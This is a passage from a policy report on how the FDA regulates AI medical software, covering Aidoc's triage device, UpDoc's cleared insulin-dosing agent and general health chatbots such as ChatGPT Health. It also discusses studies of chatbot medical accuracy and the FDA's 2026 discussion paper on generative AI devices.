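Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Movement during the scan, a metal hip or the aftermath of surgery can cause errors in several checks at once. Inflammation near the appendix might look like appendicitis, diverticulitis and an abscess. All the checks also use the same underlying model, so they may share its weaknesses. When errors coincide, false flags are concentrated on fewer scans, and more scans have none.

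The study's figures set limits on how much this could help. The share of clean scans flagged must be between 4.3%, the false alert rate for the worst single finding (abscesses), and 26.6%, the sum of all 11 rates. Aidoc could have calculated the exact share by running the software on scans with none of the findings, but the public summary gives results only for each finding separately. Everyday scans may also differ from the test cases, many of which showed other diseases.

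A hospital's choice of setting matters more than these refinements. Like most such software, the device gives each scan a score and raises a flag above a threshold. Aidoc tested five thresholds for each finding. The table gives the averages for three of them and the share of clean scans flagged if errors were independent:

| Setting | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity | Clean scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
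| Highest sensitivity | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Highest specificity | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

Aidoc also advertises sensitivity "up to 98.5%" and specificity "up to 99.7%". AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* shows that these figures come from opposite settings, so a hospital cannot get both at once.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 abdominal scans, and 100 of them show one of the 11 findings. At the default setting, the software would correctly flag about 97 of those 100, but it would also flag about 213 of the 900 clean scans, so fewer than a third of the flagged scans would be urgent. At the highest specificity, it would flag about 92 urgent scans and 31 clean ones. Five more urgent scans would stay in the normal queue, but about three-quarters of the flagged scans would be urgent, so a radiologist would have much better reason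 to open those first. Mistakes of either kind do fairly little harm here because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Too many false flags would mainly make the flags useless for deciding which scans to read first.

Aidoc says that CARE produces roughly ten times fewer false alerts than single-condition tools. Its press release compares CARE with the "best-in-class" tools, while *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, an Aidoc product page, compares it with the "prior generation", an easier standard. Neither gives the numbers behind the claim. For a rough comparison, Aidoc's own aortic dissection tool wrongly flagged 7.2% of scans without a dissection at its default setting, while the 11 findings average 2.4%, about a third as many. This could overstate the improvement, because dissection may be harder to recognize. It could also understate it, because the dissection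 tool was itself built on a foundation model and older tools could well have done worse. The improvement looks real, but the public evidence does not establish that it is tenfold.

### Drafting a whole report

Clearing a model finding by finding works when the sponsor can list the uses and experts can agree on the right answer for each, as is the case for many imaging tasks. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and is also built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The same month, Aidoc received a breakthrough designation for chest X-ray triage, again for named findings.

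Aidoc also wants to use CARE to draft reports. Its First Read software writes the text of a chest X-ray report, and in June 2026 it too received a breakthrough designation. First Read remains an investigational product, as the designation is not a clearance. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, according to Aidoc (2026), but the company told MedTech Dive that the software should report on more than 100 findings. Aidoc declined to publish the list before the product goes on sale.

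Aidoc specified the findings in advance, so it could try the same method again and test whether each draft correctly reports each finding as present or absent. At 280 cases per finding, 100 findings would require 28,000 test cases if each scan were used for only one finding, and some conditions are probably too rare to supply 140 positive examples. False alerts would also add up faster. If each of the 100 findings had 98% specificity and errors were independent, the drafts for 87% of normal X-rays would contain at least one false statement.

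Even a perfect score on the list would leave much of the report untested. A report also covers where an abnormality is, how large it is, whether it has grown since the last exam and what the doctor should do next. A draft could correctly report a collapsed lung but put it on the wrong side. Two good radiologists will also describe the same X-ray differently, so there is often no single reference text to grade a draft against.

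AI that drafts reports can pass FDA review when the subject is narrow. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) describes a cleared product that finds and characterizes lesions on breast ultrasounds and writes reports on them. A report on one organ and one kind of abnormality can be wrong in far fewer ways than a report on everything visible in the chest.

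Unlike a triage flag, a draft also becomes part of the radiologist's work. A radiologist must sign every First Read report but may look at the image less carefully when starting from a fluent draft, a risk that Aidoc acknowledges. To measure that risk, the company would have to test radiologists using the software, whereas for the 11 findings it had to test only the software.

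## UpDoc: a conversational agent cleared as a dose calculator

Nobody can list in advance everything that might come up in a conversation with a patient, the way Aidoc could list every finding its triage software looks for. UpDoc, a startup founded by Stanford physicians, still got a conversational product through the ordinary 510(k) route by separating the conversation from the medical decision. Its app talks by voice or text with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take.

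The FDA received the submission, K253281, on September 29, 2025, and cleared it 85 days later, on December 23. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) classified the device as a Class II drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. UpDoc named the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator made by Hygieia, as its predicate.

### Fixed code computes the dose

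A clinician sets up the treatment plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rules for adjusting the dose. It also covers what should happen if the patient reports very high or low glucose or certain symptoms. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.

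The app relies on two pieces of cloud software, a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service. The public documents don't describe how they exchange data. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from UpDoc's patents and FDA documents that the conversational part turns the patient's words into structured facts, such as a number or a yes, and passes them to fixed rules that compute the dose. The rules are *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

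Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day and has a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The clinician's plan adds two units if the average of three morning readings is above that range. The patient reports 148, 155 and 160, which average 154, so the software raises the dose to 22 units. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, no single adjustment can exceed 20%, or four units for this patient. If the patient mentions a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

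Patients using d-Nav type their readings on a keypad. UpDoc argued that both products have the same intended use, because each calculates the next insulin dose under a clinician's prescription, and it presented voice and chat as additional ways to enter data. But UpDoc can raise a dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, while d-Nav raises it at most once a week. Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc also takes symptoms into account. The FDA accepted these differences and did not require a De Novo request, a decision Innolitics attributes to the narrow, well-controlled use.

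### What UpDoc tested

In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA wrote "Not applicable" under the heading for clinical studies. UpDoc's summary for the same submission confirms that the company did no clinical testing.

In human factors studies, UpDoc watched people like its future users carry out the tasks that matter for safety. The patients varied in their experience with technology and with managing diabetes, and clinicians tested the portal. The FDA concluded that users could operate the device without errors that would endanger patients. UpDoc also supplied software documentation at the level the agency expects when a failure could seriously harm someone, including a risk analysis, cybersecurity work and tests across the expected uses. Neither public summary gives the number of participants or any error rate.

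This is reasonable for the dosing code, because a clinician chooses the rules and engineers can check whether the code follows them without giving anyone insulin. The conversation is harder to judge from documentation. The Aidoc summary shows how often the software missed appendicitis, but UpDoc and the FDA published no figure for how often the Conversation Service correctly records what a patient reports, though the FDA may have seen one.

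UpDoc's publicity cites a clinical trial that its founders ran at Stanford before they started the company. The trial, published as *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to either usual care or daily check-ins with an Amazon smart speaker. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the speaker had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The speaker group had its insulin doses adjusted 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for the usual-care group. *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) presents the result as a finding about UpDoc's technology.

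That overstates the connection. The trial software ran on Alexa and was itself "rules based and deterministic", so the trial did not test a large language model. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, described it as a research system that predated the company. The trial does support the idea behind the product, that patients do better when software adjusts their insulin every few days under a doctor's plan, but it was too small to establish safety. Nobody in the speaker group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with 16 people, the true risk over eight weeks could have been as high as one in six.

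### The change control plan omits the language model

The FDA authorized UpDoc's change control plan along with the device. Its decision summary refers to six categories of change but numbers only five, and UpDoc's summary also gives five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The default glucose target, the number of readings averaged, the highest dose a clinician can set, the symptoms the software recognizes |
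| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Adjusting mealtime doses for carbohydrates, sliding scales that tie the dose to the current reading |
| User interface | Instructions and screens in Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts |
| Data input | Readings from Apple's health software or new glucose monitors, additional input modes such as voice commands |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. The updated software must pass all its automated tests. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and unit conversions must be error-free. UpDoc tells users about changes through the app, the portal and revised labeling.

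These conditions suit ordinary code, because a program that converts a reading correctly once will convert it correctly every time. A language model might record the same sentence correctly 999 times and then get it wrong, so passing a test once is weaker evidence that it works.

Replacing the language model is not among the listed changes, so the general rule for software changes would apply, and UpDoc would make the initial judgment about whether the new model needed a new 510(k). It would have a fair case for recording its reasoning and releasing the update without one, because the dosing code, the clinician's limits and the symptom lock would stay the same. The change would therefore be smaller than in a product whose language model chose the dose.

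But a new model might misrecord readings or symptoms that the old one recorded correctly, and the code would then calculate a dose from wrong information. If the app shows patients each recorded value and waits for them to confirm it before the code runs, a new model adds little risk. Without such a step, UpDoc would struggle to justify switching to another developer's model on its own authority.

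According to Innolitics, a trade publication reported in 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that clinical AI systems work better as frontier models improve. But the FDA's public record doesn't list a model or version, so a hospital couldn't use it to learn whether UpDoc has changed models since the 2024 report.

UpDoc could have asked to include model replacement in its plan. The necessary test would be easier to write than one for the symptom checker described earlier, because UpDoc's model has to extract a few facts that have right answers. The company could record patients reporting known readings and symptoms in many accents and phrasings, and set a maximum error rate for any new model.

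### Has the FDA authorized a generative device?

The two public summaries describe voice and chat but don't mention a language model or any other form of AI. On June 25, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared the first software as a medical device "that uses patient-facing large language models". But in September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion about generative AI in June, two weeks before UpDoc's announcement.

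A large language model is ordinarily considered generative AI, and Healthcare Dive described it that way when mentioning UpDoc's clearance. Both statements could still have been made in good faith, for several possible reasons.

The FDA most likely classified UpDoc by the part that produces its medical output, which is the fixed code that computes the insulin instruction. On this view, the language model is a way to enter data. That would explain why the FDA accepted a 510(k), even though in its 2024 briefing it expected the technology in generative devices to raise new questions of safety and effectiveness.

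The department may also have relied on an incomplete list. The FDA compiles *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* mainly by searching products' public summaries for AI terms, which would miss UpDoc. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

A third possibility is that the product UpDoc announced in June differs from the one the FDA cleared in December. Innolitics wondered at the time whether a newer clearance had yet to appear in the public database, but two law firms, McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe, connect the announcement to the December letter. Steptoe describes the dosing logic as locked down and the language model as handling the conversation. Neither the FDA nor UpDoc has publicly reconciled the two statements.

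Other generative tools hold breakthrough designations but not clearances. The known ones are:

| Tool | Function | Designation reported |
|---|---|---|
| RecovryAI | A clinical application that patients use directly | March 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to finalize | March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | June 2026 |
| Modella AI | Analyzes pathology images together with clinical data | By September 2026 |
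| Harrison.ai's reporting software | Drafts radiology reports from the image, earlier scans and the patient's history | November 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service reported the RecovryAI designation, and MedTech Dive described Modella's. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported that Cognita's was apparently the first for a generative model in radiology. The list is probably incomplete because the FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorizes the device unless the company has done so (*Breakthrough Devices Program*). Most designated devices remain unauthorized. Harrison.ai puts the share that has ever reached the market at 16% (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

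Most of these companies want the FDA to authorize a device whose generated text contains the medical content, which UpDoc avoided submitting. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut radiologists' reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and Cognita's owner claims an 18% gain in efficiency, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. Fixed rules could not write such reports, so these companies cannot confine the model as UpDoc did.

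### What confinement gains and costs

Because the model's role is confined, UpDoc had a predicate device and was reviewed in less than three months. Confining the model also protects patients, since a language model that chose doses might recommend 200 units instead of 20. In UpDoc's design, the model's output should not be able to raise a dose above the clinician's maximum, and the 20% default limits each dose change.

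The limits offer less protection when the code receives wrong information. Suppose the patient in the earlier example has a dangerously low reading of 58, and the Conversation Service records 158. The patient should be told to eat something sweet and should probably take less insulin. Based on the false high reading, the software may instead keep the dose the same or raise it. A cap of four units limits the size of an increase but does not prevent one. Similarly, the software locks when a patient reports an unexpected symptom, but only if the model recognizes a remark such as "I've felt a bit off since lunch" as a symptom.

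Innolitics considers this the main remaining risk from the language model. A connected meter removes much of this risk for glucose readings, and averaging reduces the effect of a single mistake, but neither helps with symptoms. Vakili also told Healthcare Innovation that physicians at the hospitals using UpDoc still double-check the system.

If UpDoc made a consequential mistake in one conversation in 1,000, 10,000 patients checking in daily would experience about ten mistakes a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, UpDoc would need roughly 3,000 test conversations without one. Staff could script these conversations with the correct answers known in advance, and nobody would have to take insulin for the test. The FDA could reasonably ask for the results and publish them, as it does for imaging software.

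The other drawback is that the device is less general than its language model. The model could presumably discuss a patient's blood pressure pills or a new rash, but in the cleared device it collects information for an insulin plan. UpDoc's June announcement also mentions lab orders and coordination with care teams, and Vakili says the approach works for any chronic disease, but the clearance covers only insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes. Extending the device to blood pressure would require another set of fixed rules and very likely another submission, however capable the model already was.

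In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of a less confined product, an autonomous clinical AI system. In a program on heart disease, ARPA-H expects to work with the FDA on a regulatory framework for patient-facing clinical agents, so it evidently does not think UpDoc's clearance supplied one. Steptoe's lawyers expect companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. Each such change would weaken the comparison with d-Nav. If the language model chose the insulin dose, UpDoc could no longer present the conversation as another way to enter data, and Innolitics thinks such a product would probably need a De Novo request and more clinical evidence.

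## General chatbots in medical use without clearance

UpDoc needed FDA clearance for an app in which a language model records a patient's glucose readings and fixed code calculates the insulin dose. The same patient could type those readings into ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and ask how much insulin to take, though the FDA has never cleared ChatGPT for that use.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from the 230 million reported in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include both people planning exercise routines and people with worrying symptoms. People also use other chatbots. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites a January 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for health information, in which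 84% used ChatGPT and 49% used Google's Gemini.

A chatbot can answer medical questions without clearance if its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose. Even a chatbot with a medical purpose may be excused from review under an exemption for software that advises health professionals or under a policy on general wellness products.

### How the FDA infers intent

The federal regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, lets the FDA look beyond a company's claims to a product's design and distribution. The FDA added the wording on design in 2021. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* gives the example of a company that knows people use its product for a purpose that isn't on its label or in its advertising. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) also lists internal company documents and consumers' intentions as possible evidence of intended use.

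A disclaimer is therefore relevant but not decisive. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot that can read a user's medical records, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this is not enough, because OpenAI knows that people will ask about a lingering cough or a strange blemish and has not built the product to stop them. They treat the missing barrier as a design choice, which is evidence of intent.

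The regulation partly supports this argument. It protects companies that merely know about another use only when health care providers are using an authorized or exempt device that way, so it does not cover an unauthorized chatbot used by patients. Still, the regulation says only that knowledge *may* show intent. Search engine companies also know that people look up symptoms, and few people would call a search engine a medical device. Martin and Peile reply that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's records, unlike older sites such as WebMD. That makes their case stronger for a product connected to medical records than for a plain chatbot.

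The FDA has not acted on this reading, and MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the agency's purview. The broad search for evidence of intended use matters mostly for companies that have not submitted anything to the agency, because once a company files a 510(k), the FDA determines intended use from the proposed labeling, according to its *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices*.

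### General and specific uses

Long before chatbots, the FDA faced a similar problem with devices that doctors can use for many purposes. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) covers companies that have clearance for a general use and want to advertise a specific one. It ranks claims for diagnostic devices on four levels, from general to specific. The first is that a device measures something or produces an image. The second names a group of patients or part of the body, the third names a clinical purpose such as screening, and the fourth names an effect on patients' health.

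Reviewers ask whether the specific use brings new risks, affects public health much more, or goes beyond what doctors already accept. They also consider whether the old performance measures still apply, whether the device is a tool or the treatment itself, whether it now needs another product to work safely, and whether design changes have made it less suitable for its other uses. The guidance includes these decisions:

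| General use | Specific use | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound to examine soft tissue | Distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves | Equivalent |
| Ultrasound to examine soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | Not equivalent |
| Test for a stomach bacterium in ulcer patients | The same test in children with ulcers | Equivalent |
| Test for a clotting protein in people who may lack it | Predicting strokes in adults without symptoms | Not equivalent |

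An ultrasound machine might produce much the same image of a tendon and a breast lump, but the FDA treated the claim about breast lumps differently because a false negative could persuade a doctor to postpone a biopsy. By analogy, saying that a chatbot "explains medical information" is a general claim, while saying that it "tells you whether a lump is cancer" is a specific one, even if the same model does both.

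The analogy with ultrasound is limited because the FDA had already cleared ultrasound for a general medical use, but it has never reviewed a chatbot's general use, answering questions of any kind. A doctor who uses a cleared ultrasound machine to examine a breast lump also has training that most chatbot users lack.

### The exemption for advice to professionals

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded *clinical decision support*, software that helps with medical decisions, from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued it on January 29 to replace a three-week-old version.

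| The software must | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, signals or patterns | Using one glucose result from a laboratory | Using a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Work with medical information | Using symptoms, a radiologist's written report or published studies | Using data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Listing treatments in order of priority | Directing the treatment, or advising a patient |
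| Let the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Showing how the patient's facts match a practice guideline | Advising on an emergency that leaves no time to check |

According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026), the main change from the FDA's 2022 version concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For example, software may suggest one particular antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will decide whether only one option was appropriate. Such software also remains legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law.

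Critics of the 2022 version of the guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the FDA was adding conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that FDA Commissioner Martin Makary wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without seeking public comment.

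The requirement for independent review is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. A model can cite studies, but the citations do not show how they affected its answer, and its explanation may not describe how it produced that answer. If a tool quotes the relevant guideline and links to it, a doctor can check the guideline. The agency also worries about *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, especially when they are in a hurry.

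The exemption does not cover consumer chatbots. The FDA holds that software functions giving patients or caregivers such recommendations "meet the definition of a device". Software that lists treatment options for asthma can therefore be exempt if it is intended for doctors but count as a device function if it is intended for patients. The FDA's other policies determine whether it enforces the rules for the patient version.

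### The wellness policy and Dexcom

One of those policies covers *general wellness products*, which promote a healthy lifestyle and carry little risk. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product may encourage sleep, fitness or weight control. It may also mention certain diseases, for instance by claiming that exercise can help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The FDA does not intend to check whether such products are devices.

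The same guidance sets conditions for consumer sensors, which became contentious after the FDA sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter in 2025. A product may now estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin and report the figure for wellness purposes. It may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

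The policy fits some of what ChatGPT does with health data. In OpenAI's July announcement, one illustration shows the chatbot recommending a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner because the user missed a workout. According to the announcement, ChatGPT can also compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones and help users consider the options a doctor discussed. If the chatbot names the disease a result suggests or recommends a treatment, it goes beyond wellness.

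Dexcom, which makes continuous glucose monitors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024. The feature analyzes users' data and gives personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission. The sensor is a medical device, and because it pierces the skin, it would not qualify for the wellness policy. Dexcom's position therefore presumably depends on treating the AI feature as a separate software function with its own purpose. Advice to walk after lunch would fit that purpose. If the feature used the same readings to recommend an insulin dose, it would perform the function for which UpDoc needed clearance.

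### One model in four settings

Suppose a woman's calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and she now gets short of breath on the stairs. Four products built on the same model receive this description, and each replies that a blood clot may have reached her lungs and that she needs emergency care today.

| Product | What the seller offers | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Help with any subject | Not a device, since the seller offers it for no medical purpose |
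| Consumer health product, such as ChatGPT Health | Help with understanding health information and records | Disputed, with no clearance required so far |
| Reference tool for doctors, such as OpenEvidence | Answers drawn from the medical literature | Not a device if it meets the four criteria |
| Diagnostic product | Identifying what is wrong with a patient | A device that needs authorization |

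The doctors' tool could lose its exemption without any change to the model. If its seller marketed it to emergency departments for spotting lung clots, it would be advising on urgent decisions, and the FDA says software that does this fails the fourth criterion. If the seller let doctors upload a CT scan for the model to read, the tool would fail the first criterion. An ordinary reference tool presumably keeps its exemption when a doctor consults it in an emergency, because the seller did not offer it for that use.

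A small company may sell a diagnostic product built on a model it rents from a large developer. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a later seller that intends a different use from the original maker's must supply labeling for the new use. The small company therefore becomes the sponsor and needs FDA authorization, while the developer can keep selling the general chatbot.

OpenAI has blurred the distinction between its general chatbot and its consumer health product. ChatGPT Health began as a separate space within ChatGPT, but people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the chatbot. In July 2026 OpenAI responded by letting users connect their records to ordinary conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol. The same chatbot might now consult a patient's records while helping them choose a restaurant,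 so a seller's description of a separate health product is a less useful guide to intended use.

OpenAI also trains its models specifically for health conversations and works with hundreds of physicians to test them. A regulator could cite this as evidence that the company designed ChatGPT for medical use. But much of the training teaches the model to recognize emergencies and express uncertainty. If the FDA treated that work as proof of medical intent, developers would have a reason to do less of it.

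A single conversation can also change character, as when a user begins by asking what a blood test measures and ends by asking whether to stop a drug. The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper does not change the policy on decision support.

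### Experiments with general models

Developers might try to keep a general model outside device law by instructing it not to behave like a device. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's guidelines for unregulated decision support, then presented a range of clinical scenarios. Both models still readily gave device-like advice. They did so most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

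Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The emergency result also shows a problem with the instruction itself. A list of possibilities to consider at leisure would comply with the guidelines, but directly telling the woman with the swollen calf to get help would be much safer. The published version of the study, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), concluded that such models may need regulation if health care organizations formally deploy them for clinical use.

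*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a larger experiment, tested whether chatbots help people identify a likely medical condition and decide what to do. Researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
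|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The researchers blamed the interaction between users and models, and found that neither medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients had predicted the failures. Testing the software alone was reasonable for Aidoc's triage tools because a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but it could be badly misleading for a chatbot that patients use by themselves.

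This result is also dated, because the trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which their developers have since replaced. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing context. That might fix part of the problem, but only another trial with real users would show how much.

Users with medical training may get more from the same technology. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students reasoned better about diagnoses with a model's help. But the trial took place at a single institution and used only three cases, all with typical symptoms. Study staff also made sure the model received all the case information, which nobody does for a patient at home.

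The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health appeared in February 2026, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine and presented each to the chatbot under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. The chatbot handled the middle levels of urgency well, but AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overrated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. The emergency figure is less precise than one based on 960 independent responses, because only some of the 60 cases were emergencies and the 16 versions of each were closely related.

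The test covered the version that OpenAI launched in January. In July, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander told reporters that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. These figures, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, come from OpenAI's own evaluations. The models have probably improved a good deal, but OpenAI's cases may also be easier. Running the Mount Sinai cases on the newer models would help show how much each factor contributed.

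Even a low error rate matters with so many users. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly health users described a real emergency, that would be 300,000 people. A model that missed 1% of these emergencies would fail 3,000 people each week, and one that missed 52% would fail 156,000.

### Should device law cover general chatbots?

People who want more oversight object that the law requires review of narrow products but not of the most widely used ones. A company must support a precise medical claim with evidence but can avoid that requirement by disclaiming medical use, so the rules also reward vagueness. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for clearer rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight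 of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

Defenders of the current approach answer that people need information, and that a licensed doctor who can check a recommendation does not need the FDA to check it first. For patients, they emphasize access. Alexander told reporters that the average American doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that many people cannot get timely care. The randomized study offers modest support for this side, because people using the older chatbots did no better and no worse than the control group, so taking the chatbots away might not have improved their decisions.

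Full enforcement would also have nearly the same effect as a ban. The rule described earlier would require 8,000 positive cases to test a hypothetical symptom checker on just 20 diseases, and a general chatbot will discuss thousands. Its developer would probably make it refuse medical questions instead. The federal government would also have to consider its own chatbot, America.gov. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports both correct and incorrect answers to 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects.

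The access argument is a good reason to allow medical answers, but a weaker reason to leave them untested. A regulator could start with one function, such as recognizing emergencies. If a model recognized every emergency in a test of about 300 varied cases, testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases. They would also need to include non-urgent cases, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the hospital would otherwise pass. And they would need to test with real users, because the model's performance alone is a poor guide to what patients will do. This would take far less work than reviewing every possible answer. But the FDA would have to decide that the function makes the chatbot a device before it could require such testing under device law.

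Courts may act sooner than the FDA. On July 22, 2026, the day before OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all American adults, former Florida pastor Scott Winters sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Winters claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He is asking the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, a condition the FDA has not imposed.

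## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

On August 18, 2026, four weeks after Winters sued OpenAI, the FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that contain generative AI. Its 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions, all about products that already count as devices. Covington points out that the FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices, so the paper does not help determine whether ChatGPT is one.

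The paper is not binding, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It does not tell sponsors what evidence to submit. The agency takes no position on whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit within existing processes, while those about monitoring after sale may require new authority. Some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

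Many companies had expected draft guidance by now. Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away, and the FDA's slow progress on change control plans supports the longer estimate.

### A grid for risk

The FDA would score each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. It starts with plain information, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease. Next comes information that directs someone to act, then action under a clinician's supervision, and finally fully autonomous action. The other scale is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The FDA's own examples, as given in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), fit into a small table:

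| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A company could not lower its score by choosing softer words. An output can direct a patient without using the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

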